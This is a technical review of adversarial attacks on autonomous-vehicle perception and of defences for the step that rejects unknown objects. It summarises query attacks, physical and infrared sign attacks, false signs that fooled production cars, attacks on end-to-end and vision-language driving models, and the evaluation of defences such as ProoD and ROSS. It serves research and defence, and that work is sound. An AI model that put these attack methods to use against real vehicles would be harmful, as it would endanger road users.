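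An attacker who buys a unit could get the vehicle's actual software. The attacker would still need a way to supply images and read the results, and the unit might show only a few labels or none. Several manufacturers may also buy the same perception model from one supplier. An attacker could then query the model in the most accessible product. A perturbation that works there may also work in the other products if they run the same version and prepare images the same way.

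A moving vehicle is a poor target for a query attack, even if the attacker has weeks to spare, because changes in light and distance also affect its responses and make the boundary harder to find. When Chen, Jordan and Wainwright attacked a classifier that takes a vote over randomly altered copies of each image, their search for the boundary became unstable and they had to make it less precise. The attack still succeeded on 82% of handwritten digits within 2,000 queries, with a generous perturbation budget of 0.3, so randomness alone is not a reliable defence. The number of attempts needed is a much greater obstacle on a road.

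An attacker who can make only a few queries could combine them with a substitute model. Feng and colleagues used substitutes to guide their queries, and their attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.53% when the substitute and target were trained on different data. The attacker could also make all the queries on a workbench, but the finished perturbation would still have to work as a physical object on the road.

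### Limiting and monitoring queries

A limit on queries works best when the attacker sees only labels. With a cap of 1,000 queries per user, HopSkipJumpAttack would have had to change the median ImageNet image in its test by 15/255. The same cap would hardly have affected Square Attack, which uses scores and needed a median of 24 queries or fewer. A provider can make scores less useful by adding noise to them, as *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposes. If the noise is ten times as large as the difference the attacker is trying to measure, averaging it down to the size of that difference takes roughly 100 repeated queries.

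Providers can also watch for many nearly identical images, which query attacks tend to submit. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced this approach. The system stores a compact description of each image it receives and compares every new image with the stored ones. If the similarity is too high, it can refuse the query or ban the account. *Blacklight* (2020) argues that the original detector catches only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, which leaves room for an attacker with several accounts. Blacklight compares short fingerprints of images across all users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that Blacklight has cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

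*Stateful Detection* reported that its defence withstood attackers who disguised their queries, but *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes later adaptive attacks that adjust their changes to stay below the similarity threshold. In malware detection, *MalProtect* (2023) found that query attacks evaded earlier monitoring systems at least 60% of the time in most cases. They evaded its own system, which also looks for signs other than similarity, at most about 18% of the time. Another approach counts how many of a user's queries fall close to a decision boundary, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that an attacker who has reached the boundary is probably already close to success.

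Monitoring for similar images suits an online service much better than a vehicle. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* warns that harmless sequences, such as stills from a security camera, can trigger an alarm. A vehicle camera recording ten frames a second produces 600 nearly identical images during a one-minute wait at a red light, so a similarity alarm inside the vehicle would go off constantly. A supplier can monitor queries to its own servers, but not those an attacker sends to a purchased unit kept offline.

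## Moving from altered image files to real roads

An attacker who has perfected a perturbation on an offline unit has only an altered image file, in which they chose the value of every pixel. On a road, they can change an object or the light falling on it, and the vehicle's own camera then records the result from many positions as the vehicle moves. Most physical experiments have used traffic signs, so they give only indirect evidence about debris such as an office chair.

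### What happens between the object and the model

A sign's apparent size, angle and lighting change as a vehicle approaches. The camera adjusts its exposure and colour balance, and the software may crop the sign and shrink it before classifying it. Attackers therefore average over random changes, as some transfer attacks do, and look for a perturbation δ with a low average loss:

average of L(t(x + δ)) over random changes t

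In expectation over transformation, the attacker chooses a perturbation that keeps the loss L low on average across many transformations t. Each t alters the image's size, angle or brightness, and L is low when the model gives the output the attacker wants. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) also sets a minimum size for the perturbation, because very small changes can disappear in printing and filming.

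Results still depend on conditions such as distance and lighting. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) tests images on the road surface that make a detector report an object where there is none. The images worked best from 9 to 10 m away. Closer up, the camera could miss part of the image, and further away the image covered too few pixels. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, made a detector report a stop sign in 85.4% of cases in sunshine but only 47.8% at night. Their false speed-limit sign worked more than 96% of the time in both sunshine and darkness.

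A perturbation also has to keep working from frame to frame. In a drive-by test in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), a classifier gave one altered stop sign the attacker's target label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) points out that a car fooled in one frame can correct itself in another, and argues for testing whole driving scenarios.

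### Counting approaches instead of frames

A per-frame success rate can be a poor guide to what happens on a single approach to a sign, especially for cars that store signs in memory. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four production models they tested still had the sign in memory, whereas ordinary tracking keeps an object for about three seconds at most.

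Suppose a car can recognise a sign from distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to register the sign. It then has about

m = d / (v·t)

separate chances to do so. To hide a real sign from a car with this kind of memory, an attack must succeed at every chance. To make the car see a false sign, it needs to succeed only once:

P(sign hidden) = h₁ · h₂ · … · hₘ

P(false sign seen) = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₘ)

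Here hⱼ and aⱼ are the success rates of the two attacks at chance j. A car that travels at 10 m/s, can recognise signs from 40 m away and needs one second to recognise a sign has four chances. An attack that hides the sign 70% of the time at each chance succeeds on 24% of approaches (0.7⁴). An attack that creates a false sign 30% of the time at each chance succeeds on 76% of approaches (1 − 0.7⁴).

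The formulas assume the chances are independent. If low sun decided the result for a whole approach, the two rates would stay at 70% and 30%. Experimenters can avoid this assumption by counting each approach as one trial and recording whether the vehicle had the right information when it needed to act.

For unknown objects, the effect of memory depends on which result the software keeps. If one "unknown" result is enough to register the office chair as an obstacle, an attacker has to prevent that result every time the software classifies the chair. If the software instead keeps the first known class it assigns, making it mistake the chair for a known object once could be enough.

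### Hidden signs in simulation and in commercial cars

Two studies show how much weaker sign-hiding attacks become when they are tested on a whole driving system instead of the detector alone. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed altered stop signs outdoors at distances of up to 45 m and measured how often four detectors found them. They then simulated a vehicle that detected signs at those rates and drove it towards a stop sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. Although the most effective attack succeeded in 71.2% of frames, the vehicle never ran the sign, because the tracker always picked it up before the vehicle reached its braking distance.

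Most of that 71.2% would have occurred without the attack. The same detector never found an unaltered sign more than 20 m away, and averaging its misses on unaltered signs in the same way gives 66.4%. The attack therefore added about five percentage points, which a baseline measurement would have shown.

An attack that accounted for the vehicle's braking and the sign's apparent size at each distance raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points. The earlier result of zero may also understate the risk, because the simulation dropped detections at random within each distance range. Real misses can come in long runs, for instance because of glare, and these make a tracker more likely to lose a sign.

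Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published attacks on real cars, in work presented at the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). They computed each attack on two substitute models and tried to hide stop signs or 25 mph signs from four recent cars of popular brands. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign. They tested each combination in three drives on a sunny rooftop car park.

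The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that proposed the attacks.

Memory can explain at most part of the difference. One car did not store stop signs in memory, yet all six attacks on it failed. The car that two attacks fooled did store them. Differences between the substitute models and the cars' own models probably mattered too.

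The low speed may have made the test harder for the attacker. At 5 mph, the car park's speed limit, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m and has many chances to register a sign, whereas at 30 mph it takes under four seconds. Three runs are also too few to rule out an effective attack, since one that succeeds on 63% of approaches would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. The 28 failures together are much stronger evidence that these attacks do not work on cars in general than any one failure is.

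### Infrared patterns on signs

Infrared light can change how a sign appears to some cameras without a driver noticing, because those cameras record light that people cannot see. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, NDSS 2026) describes an attack that projects infrared patterns onto genuine signs, either to change the label a model assigns or to stop a detector from finding the sign. The attack is black-box and relies on the model's output probabilities. The table gives success rates in per cent, measured over ten patterns for each aim with a parked camera and as shares of frames with a moving car.

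| Aim | Parked, indoors | Parked, outdoors | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as the lowest limit | 100 | 90 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Speed limit read as the highest limit | 100 | 80 | 93.7 | 90.0 |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100 | 100 | 96.3 | 84.5 |
| Any wrong label | 100 | 100 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Sign hidden | 100 | 100 | 79.8 | 85.7 |

The attack also had a 90% success rate with a second type of camera. In tests on image files, 56–77% of the patterns computed on one classifier fooled another with a different architecture.

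Brightness limits the attack more. The parked tests took place at about 1,000 lux, typical of an overcast day. In simulated tests on German signs, the attack's success rate at making a speed limit sign read as the lowest limit fell from 96.1% at 10 lux to 4.7% at 5,000 lux. Wang, Xie and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on sunny afternoons, so the infrared results provide little evidence about daytime driving in good weather. The attack also assumes a camera without an infrared filter and a vehicle that relies on cameras alone.

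The researchers tested their own models, and no vehicle reacted to the signs. How often the attack would succeed over a whole approach depends heavily on how quickly a car registers a sign. At 30 km/h, the 30 m approach takes 3.6 seconds. Suppose the car remembers a sign once it registers it, and the chance of hiding the sign is independent from one interval to the next. If the car needed a full second to register the sign, hiding it in 85.7% of frames would succeed on about 57% of approaches. If it needed a tenth of a second, the figure would be below 1%.

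### False familiarity from DARTS to commercial cars

The infrared attack starts from genuine signs, so it tests for missed detections and confusion between known classes. *DARTS* provides early evidence of false familiarity. Sitawarin and colleagues altered company logos and blank coloured discs to make a classifier trained on 43 types of German sign label them as particular signs. When the researchers had full access to the classifier, 85.7% of the altered logos received the intended label as image files, and 65.1% did after random changes in angle, brightness and size.

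The road test involved driving towards printed signs from about 25 m away at 16 km/h and analysing every fifth frame. The road figures are shares of the frames in which the software detected a sign. The black-box test used the same signs on a second classifier with a different architecture but the same training data.

| Starting image | White-box, road | Black-box, image files | Black-box, road |
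|---|---|---|---|
| Logos | 52.5% | 14.3% | 32.7% |
| Blank signs | 96.5% | 3.3% | 97.7% |

The black-box attack seems to work better on the road than on image files because of how the researchers chose the signs. The results for image files are averages over all the altered images. For the road test, the researchers printed two signs of each kind, chosen because they had done well in simulation, and reported only the better one for the black-box attack. An attacker could use their own model to choose signs that do well in simulation, but would need feedback from the target to learn which of the two works better.

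The system rejected an input if its highest class probability fell below a threshold. Unaltered logos usually got low probabilities and labels that changed with the viewing angle. In the black-box road test, the frames where the attack succeeded had an average probability of about 0.92, so a threshold of 0.95 might have rejected many of them. Unaltered blank signs already got high probabilities, although their labels were unstable. The system would often have accepted these signs without the attack, so the attack mainly controlled which known class it chose.

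Later work is stronger evidence of a threat to cars people own. Ma and colleagues created pictures that look like advertisements or street art but that detectors misidentify as signs. Across eight detectors, their false stop signs succeeded in 82.7% of digitally composed scenes. An older attack averaged 17.0% because it worked well only on the model used to create it, where it reached 98.6%, compared with at most 20.4% on any other model.

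They also drove two production cars past the pictures, ten times in each arrangement, and cleared the cars' memory between runs. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning. The researchers had no access to the cars' models or training data, a harder condition than in *DARTS*. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% mistook the pictures for real signs, though fewer than half thought they were likely to appear in daily life.

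The contrast with the 28 failures fits the formulas, since an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. For one published method, Wang, Xie and colleagues calculated a black-box success rate per approach of 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for creating one. But the two sets of road tests used different attacks and signs, so memory may not be the only reason for the contrast.

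Ma and colleagues measured the effect on driving only in simulation. The vehicle stopped needlessly in all ten runs with their false stop sign and in none with three older versions. Their sign worked from up to 30 m away, which left the simulated vehicle time to respond, while one of the older signs worked from up to about 15 m. On the real cars, they recorded only what appeared on the displays. The manufacturers keep the software closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains a step for rejecting unknown objects.

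### End-to-end and vision-language driving models

An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into a path or control commands, so researchers can measure an attack's effect by how the model drives. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. The attacker could not query the models or see their parameters. One attack blurred the camera images, another distorted them with coloured stripes, and a third added "ghost objects" through small perturbations prepared in advance. The other sensors worked normally.

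The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations.

| Attack on the cameras | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects (ε = 8/255), every frame | 5.4 | 50.0 |
| Ghost objects (ε = 8/255), every 11th frame | 60.0 | 42.0 |
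| Severe stripes, every frame | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Severe stripes, every 11th frame | 21.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur was disastrous for both models, even with the other sensors intact. The smaller differences are less reliable because all the figures come from one simulated route of 1,130 m. Interfuser drove better with stripes in every 11th frame than with no attack, probably because it drove so cautiously in the normal run that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's greater resistance to its separate safety controller.

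They also tested whether OOD detection could recognise the attacked images. A detector trained only on normal images reached an AUROC of 1.0 for blur and about 0.63 for stripes. For ghost objects, which could severely disrupt the driving, it reached only 0.5, no better than chance. The test used recorded images and the detector scored whole frames, so the results do not show whether rejecting a single unknown object would have changed what the vehicle did.

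Attacks on other end-to-end models again show a gap between results on altered image files and results with physical objects. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that patches designed to work across many scenes lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3%, while digital attacks damaged the same planner substantially. A developer who tested only patches might have thought the planner robust. *UniAda* (2026) applies a single digital perturbation to all images. On three driving models, it increased the steering error by 2.9° to 8.6° more than the closest earlier method.

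Vision-language models, which can describe a scene and explain a driving decision in words, are a newer target. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents an attack that disrupts the features these models extract from an image. The attack induced wrong driving commands in several models and from different viewpoints. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether printed patches made for one architecture also work on another, and *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) also studies black-box attacks. A wrong command affects the vehicle's movement more directly than a wrong label does, but it still has to pass through the vehicle's control software and any safety checks.

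Of these studies, only the one by Sahu and colleagues appears to have tested anything like a rejection step. Some of the driving models may have no single rejection score to test.

### Whether the threat is practical or overstated

Researchers disagreed early on about how dangerous altered signs were. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, made without access to the model. However, the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cited several studies that found altered signs were not yet dangerous to object detectors.

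The case that the threat is overstated rests partly on the failed tests on commercial cars and partly on the easier options open to an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that covering a stop sign or knocking it over takes far less effort than computing a perturbation. A safe vehicle must cope with missing signs anyway. An attacker may also need little sophistication to fool the camera. In *The Translucent Patch* (2020), a plain coloured patch over a Tesla's front camera hid a stop sign from the car.

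That argument is weaker for false familiarity. People might notice and remove a counterfeit speed-limit sign, but most participants in the survey by Ma and colleagues did not see a sign in the altered pictures. Ma and colleagues also had a 97% success rate on two production cars, which shows that an outsider no longer needs the target's training data. False signs are therefore a practical threat to at least some cars, while attacks that hide signs have mostly failed on the commercial cars tested.

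Neither conclusion applies easily to a chair in the lane. Lidar can detect the chair's shape, although it cannot read the number on a speed-limit sign. A map may list permanent signs, but it will not list debris such as the chair. An attacker would have to make the whole system misjudge the chair, and the sign experiments do not measure how hard that is.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have carried out a physical black-box attack on a system that rejects unknown objects and then measured what the vehicle did.

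| Study | Physical object | Rejection step | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DARTS* | Altered logos and blank signs | Threshold on class probability | Labels in video frames |
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | Altered real signs | Unknown, closed software | Car's display |
| Ma and colleagues | Pictures that are not signs | Unknown, closed software | Car's display; stops in simulation only |
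| Sahu and colleagues | None, simulated camera attacks | OOD detector, on recorded images only | Driving in simulation |

*AdROD* (2026) studies physical attacks on driving systems but still evaluates them only at the detector. It counts an attack as successful if the detector misses an object, mislabels it or places its bounding box badly.

The missing test could take place on a closed track, with a soft dummy of an object absent from the training labels. The testers would fix the rejection threshold beforehand and prepare the attack without access to the target's parameters. They would then drive the vehicle toward altered and unaltered dummies and compare the label assigned, the distance at which the vehicle began to respond, and whether it stopped in time. Repeating the approaches with the rejection step switched off would show how much that step contributed. The test would need many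 approaches, since even 30 without a successful attack would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%.

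## Defending the rejection step and testing the defence

Developers can make the rejection step harder to fool by changing how they train the network or how they process the score it outputs. Many published defences look stronger than they are because researchers tested them with attacks that did not target the rejection score.

### Why training on altered known objects may not protect unknown ones

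The usual starting point is adversarial training. At each training step, an attack such as PGD alters the training images, and the network learns to give them their correct labels anyway. The training minimises the average, over images x of known classes, of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), with no pixel of δ larger than ε

For a photograph of a cyclist, this lowers the loss at the worst point the attack can find within the budget. An office chair has no label y and is missing from the average, so the objective does not limit how steeply the rejection score can rise near a chair.

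Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, add that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which can also weaken rejection. In their example with points on a plane, altering only the known points during training expanded the accepted region around them. This protects against false novelty, but the larger region may include unknown objects. Altering only the outliers moved the boundary inwards, which helped a little against false familiarity but could leave the known points less protected.

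Adversarial training on known classes can also help with unknown ones, because the network uses the same features for both. Features that react less to small changes in an image of a cyclist will often react less to small changes in an image of a chair.

### Feature denoising and the network by Shao and colleagues

Feature denoising tries to remove the effect of a perturbation inside the network. Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, placed denoising layers after each main block of a ResNet-18. At each location i of a feature map, the layer replaces the feature mᵢ with a weighted average over all locations:

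gᵢ = Σⱼ f(mᵢ, mⱼ) mⱼ / Σⱼ f(mᵢ, mⱼ)

The weight f is larger for locations with similar features. If a perturbation raises the features at some of these locations and lowers them at others, averaging partly cancels the changes. The layer offers no guarantee, because an attacker can look for a perturbation that shifts them all the same way. The averaging may also blur small details.

The network trains on altered images and has two extra tasks. A decoder rebuilds the unaltered image from the features of the altered one, and a second classifier predicts whether the image was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Both tasks push the network to keep information that isn't needed to distinguish the known classes but may reveal an unknown object. An OpenMax layer then performs the rejection step.

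In 2022, Shao and colleagues replaced the averaging with learned filters that scale each channel and each location of the feature map. They also trained a second network on unaltered images and made the two networks match each other's predictions. Under white-box PGD on CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave an AUROC of 66.1%, and the full method gave 73.7%. The defence adds computation mostly during training, since the vehicle would need only the encoder and the classifier.

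The table shows AUROC in per cent under the transferred PGD attack that reduced their undefended network to near chance.

| Network | Images | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Unaltered | 91.31 | 79.95 |
| Undefended | Attacked | 53.09 | 52.82 |
| Adversarial training | Attacked | 69.48 | 72.56 |
| Adversarial training with denoising layers | Attacked | 69.69 | 75.37 |
| Shao and colleagues, 2020 | Attacked | 76.46 | 76.68 |
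| Shao and colleagues, 2022 | Attacked | 79.00 | 76.75 |

Adversarial training on known classes alone recovered 43% of the lost AUROC on SVHN and 73% on CIFAR-10, while the 2022 network recovered 68% and 88%. On SVHN, the denoising layers added only 0.2 points to adversarial training, so the extra tasks probably account for most of the later improvement. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 additions gained 0.07 points, far less than the roughly 3.6-point variation across the three choices of known classes.

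These figures measure resistance to attacks on the label. Such attacks can even help the defender by making an unknown object look less familiar. Shao and colleagues left adaptive attacks for future work. Azizmalayeri and colleagues then attacked this defence's detection score directly, with a budget of 8/255, and the scores for both known and unknown images shifted drastically. Nearly all the earlier defences in their comparison did worse than chance under such attacks.

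### Training on altered outliers

A more direct remedy is to include unknown objects in the training. ALOE, one of the methods that Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested, adds a second term to the objective:

average over known images of max L(x + δ, y) + λ · average over outliers of max L(x + δ, u)

The target u gives every known class the same probability. With ten known classes, the network learns to output 0.1 for each class when given an image of a chair, even if an attacker has altered the image. λ sets how much the outliers count. Both terms matter, because ATOM, whose training altered only the outliers, failed almost completely when an attacker altered images of known classes.

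The protection depends on how closely the outliers used in training resemble the unknown objects the vehicle will meet later. Training on chairs and ladders may do little to help it detect a delivery robot. To cover more possibilities, Azizmalayeri and colleagues built ATD, in which a generator network produces artificial outliers and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from known examples. The generator produces features instead of images because features have fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate. During training, an attack alters the known images and a set of real outliers, but not the generated ones, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator.

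*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) also creates fake outliers in feature space. The method trains the model to pull the features of known and unknown inputs towards separate stable points, so that a small disturbance should die away instead of growing.

ALOE and ATD are not guaranteed to withstand an attack stronger than the one used in training. Training them also takes a lot of computation, because a ten-step attack adds about ten gradient calculations per image in every pass through the data.

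### Certified bounds on the score

A certified defence gives a mathematical limit that no perturbation within a stated budget can exceed. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) broke two published defences with better-adapted attacks and concluded that such guarantees are important for unknown inputs.

Their method relies on interval bound propagation. Every pixel starts with a range from x − ε to x + ε, and each layer turns the ranges of its inputs into ranges for its outputs:

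upper output = σ(W⁺ · upper input + W⁻ · lower input + b)

lower output = σ(W⁺ · lower input + W⁻ · upper input + b)

W⁺ contains the layer's positive weights and W⁻ its negative ones, b is a constant, and σ is the layer's activation function. If a unit computes 2a − c, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and c is between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1.

The true output always lies within the calculated range, but the range can be much too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If two units both copy the same pixel, which can vary from 0 to 1, their difference is always 0, but the method puts it between −1 and 1. This excess width builds up with each layer, so GOOD, an earlier certified detector, had to use a fairly shallow network. It reached only about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and did not scale to ImageNet.

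Meinke and colleagues avoid most of that cost in their detector, ProoD, by leaving the classifier uncertified. A separate discriminator estimates the probability p(x) that the input resembles the known data, and ProoD combines the two:

P(class | x) = P_classifier(class | x) · p(x) + (1 − p(x)) / K

K is the number of known classes. Even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, the final confidence cannot exceed

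((K − 1) / K) · p_max + 1/K

where p_max is the certified upper limit on p(x) within the budget. With ten classes and a p_max of 0.2 for a photograph of a chair, the limit is 0.28. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would reject the chair whatever the attacker did within that budget. ProoD also guarantees that confidence does not keep growing as inputs move ever further from the training data, which happens in ordinary networks of this type.

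The guarantee applies only to small changes in each pixel of a photograph for which the developer has computed the bound. It does not cover a sticker on the object.

The defence also covers only false familiarity, where the system mistakes an unknown object for a known one. Meinke and colleagues chose not to protect known images because doing so tends to lower accuracy. An attacker could therefore target the discriminator. If a perturbation lowered p(x) for a cyclist to 0.1, the final confidence would be at most 0.19 and the system would reject the cyclist.

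The training of ProoD's discriminator gives known images and outliers equal weight, as though half of everything the vehicle met were unknown. Developers can correct for this by adding a constant Δ to the discriminator's logit, but this loosens the bound. In the chair example, a Δ of 2 raises the bound from 0.28 to 0.68. Correcting fully for a road where only 1 object in 1,000 is unknown would raise it above 0.99.

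### Smoothing over random noise

Smoothing can protect a network that is already trained. The system adds random noise to several copies of an image, scores each copy and uses a typical score as the result. An attacker has to shift the scores of many copies at once to change that result.

ROSS, the May 2026 framework by Stoica and colleagues, uses 25 copies. It calculates the median score m and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how far the scores typically lie from m. The final score is

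s(x) = min(S₉₅, m) + max(0, m − S₉₅) · (1 + λ / MAD)

S₉₅ is the score that 95% of known validation images exceed. An object whose median score m is above S₉₅ gets a bonus if its scores are stable, on the theory that noise disturbs the scores of unknown objects more. If S₉₅ is 5, m is 6 and λ is 0.05, the final score is 7 with a MAD of 0.05 and 6.1 with a MAD of 0.5.

The bonus cannot change any decision if the developer also uses S₉₅ as the threshold, because s(x) reaches S₉₅ exactly when m does. It matters only for stricter thresholds and for ranking metrics such as AUROC. Stability is also not always a reliable sign that an image is known. Used alone, it had an AUROC of 34% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet, so known images there tended to be less stable than unknown ones. On both datasets, ROSS performed almost exactly like the plain median.

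The amount of noise controls the balance between performance on ordinary inputs and performance under attack. The table gives AUROC in per cent on CIFAR-10 for ROSS with GEN, a base score that measures how spread out the class probabilities are. The white-box attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Noise level | No attack | False novelty | False familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 44.8 | 18.9 |
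| 0.05 | 89.6 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 56.9 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 55.8 | 50.5 |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1. Without a defence, the same attacks cut GEN's AUROC to 26.0% for false novelty and 3.5% for false familiarity. ROSS also protects about equally against both types of attack. Its closest rival, PRO, described in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), searches for the lowest score within a small distance of the image. In the same test, AUROC with PRO was 56.0% against false novelty but only 10.5% against false familiarity.

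ROSS is a large improvement, but an AUROC of 54.3% is still close to chance. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, ROSS accepted 46% of the unaltered unknown images and 88% of the attacked ones.

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, median smoothing guarantees that a perturbation of L2 size r can move the median no further than the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the original noisy scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When r equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. But a budget of 8/255 on every value of a small CIFAR image allows an L2 change of about 1.7, which is 17 times a σ of 0.1. The limits are then practically the lowest and highest possible scores, so the guarantee is useless at that budget and the case for ROSS rests on experiments.

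An important weakness of those experiments is that the main attacks used the gradient of the base score and ignored the smoothing. When Stoica and colleagues attacked the full defence by averaging gradients over its noise, the attack was weaker, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. They explain that averaged gradients are imprecise and offer little advantage at low noise levels. That may be right, but a poorly tuned attack would have given the same result, and the check used only five noisy copies and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

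Running time rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds per image in their test, because the graphics processor handled all 25 copies of a small image together. A vehicle's processor that is already busy with full-size camera images could not process 25 copies with so little added time.

### Results that look too good

In 2022, Shao and colleagues also tested their defence on ImageNet, with 100 known classes and 900 unknown ones. The defended network classified 71.74% of known images correctly under one-step FGSM, compared with 64.76% for the undefended network on unaltered images. AUROC was also higher for the defended network under attack (72.10%) than for the undefended network without an attack (68.52%).

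This result needs explaining, because an attack should make a task harder. Shao and colleagues had seen the same pattern on TinyImageNet, and in 2020 they offered a harmless explanation. With only 20 known classes and 500 images of each, an undefended network easily memorises its training data, while training on altered images adds variety and helps a network generalise. This could also partly explain the ImageNet result, since the comparison is between two different networks. The defended network's accuracy on unaltered images would be the most useful number here, but it is not reported.

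Label leaking would be more harmful. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and its single step produces a fairly regular pattern. A network trained on many such images can learn to read the label from the pattern. Shao and colleagues used the correct labels to alter known images in both training and testing, so leaking could have occurred.

Another possible cause is masked gradients, which Square Attack exposed in a handwritten-digit network. If the gradient at the original image is tiny or points in a useless direction, a one-step attack achieves little even though a damaging perturbation exists nearby.

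Other results in the paper make the FGSM figures hard to trust. FGSM could again change each pixel six times as much as PGD, and a good attack with the larger budget should do at least as much harm. But PGD did more, cutting the defended network's ImageNet accuracy to 38.42%. On CIFAR-10, white-box FGSM left an accuracy of 93.40% and transferred FGSM left 83.01%, although an attacker with the network's own gradients should do at least as well as one without them. Better generalisation alone would not produce this reversal, but either label leaking or masked gradients could, because a perturbation from a substitute model carries a different pattern and does not depend on the target's gradient.

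A few checks on the defended network would help to tell the causes apart.

| Check | Label leaking | Masked gradients | Better generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure accuracy on unaltered images | Lower than under FGSM | About the same as under FGSM, or higher | Higher than under FGSM |
| Compute FGSM from the predicted label | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change |
| Run a query attack, which needs no gradients | Accuracy falls below the FGSM result | Can do more harm than PGD | Does no more harm than a strong PGD attack |

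The predicted label works as a check because the network already has that information, so leaking it cannot raise accuracy above the unattacked level. Raising the attack budget to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1 is also a useful check, because an attacker can then turn every image plain grey. If a classifier still does better than guessing, the attack is not working properly.

### The sharpness-aware defence of 2025

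*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) presents SaGD, a defence that needs no outlier images. SaGD trains on images altered by Jitter, an attack with random noise in its objective, and arranges the features in two curved spaces where features of the same class lie close together.

In the "sharpness-aware" part, each update first moves the network's weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, then uses the gradient at that point. This favours solutions where small changes in the weights raise the loss only a little, and makes adversarial training more stable. The rejection score depends on the distance between an input's features and those of a nearby training image.

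SaGD was tested on six sets of unknown images, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The table gives its average AUROC in per cent.

| Known classes | No attack | PGD | Jitter | FAB | FGSM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.77 | 94.70 | 95.05 | 94.68 | 92.99 | 95.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.26 | 88.13 | 88.15 | 87.88 | 86.78 | 87.32 |

Averaged over these six conditions, SaGD reached 94.83% on CIFAR-10 and 87.59% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.36% and 77.41% for ATD. Yet on CIFAR-100, four of the five attacks slightly improved SaGD's AUROC, and on CIFAR-10, one-step FGSM did more damage than PGD. The simplest explanation is that the attacks targeted the classifier rather than the distance that SaGD uses to reject inputs. They came from a standard toolbox for attacking classifiers, and Li and colleagues describe no attack on that distance. They did run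 an "adaptive" version of PGD with up to 1,000 steps, but "adaptive" here means that the attack adjusts its own step size.

In one of their side experiments, the detector responded to the attack instead of the object. When they trained the same network on FGSM images instead of Jitter images, its AUROC was 52.2% on unaltered images and 91.2% on images altered by FGSM. A vehicle with this detector would reliably reject unknown objects only while it was under the expected kind of attack.

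### An attack designed for the defence

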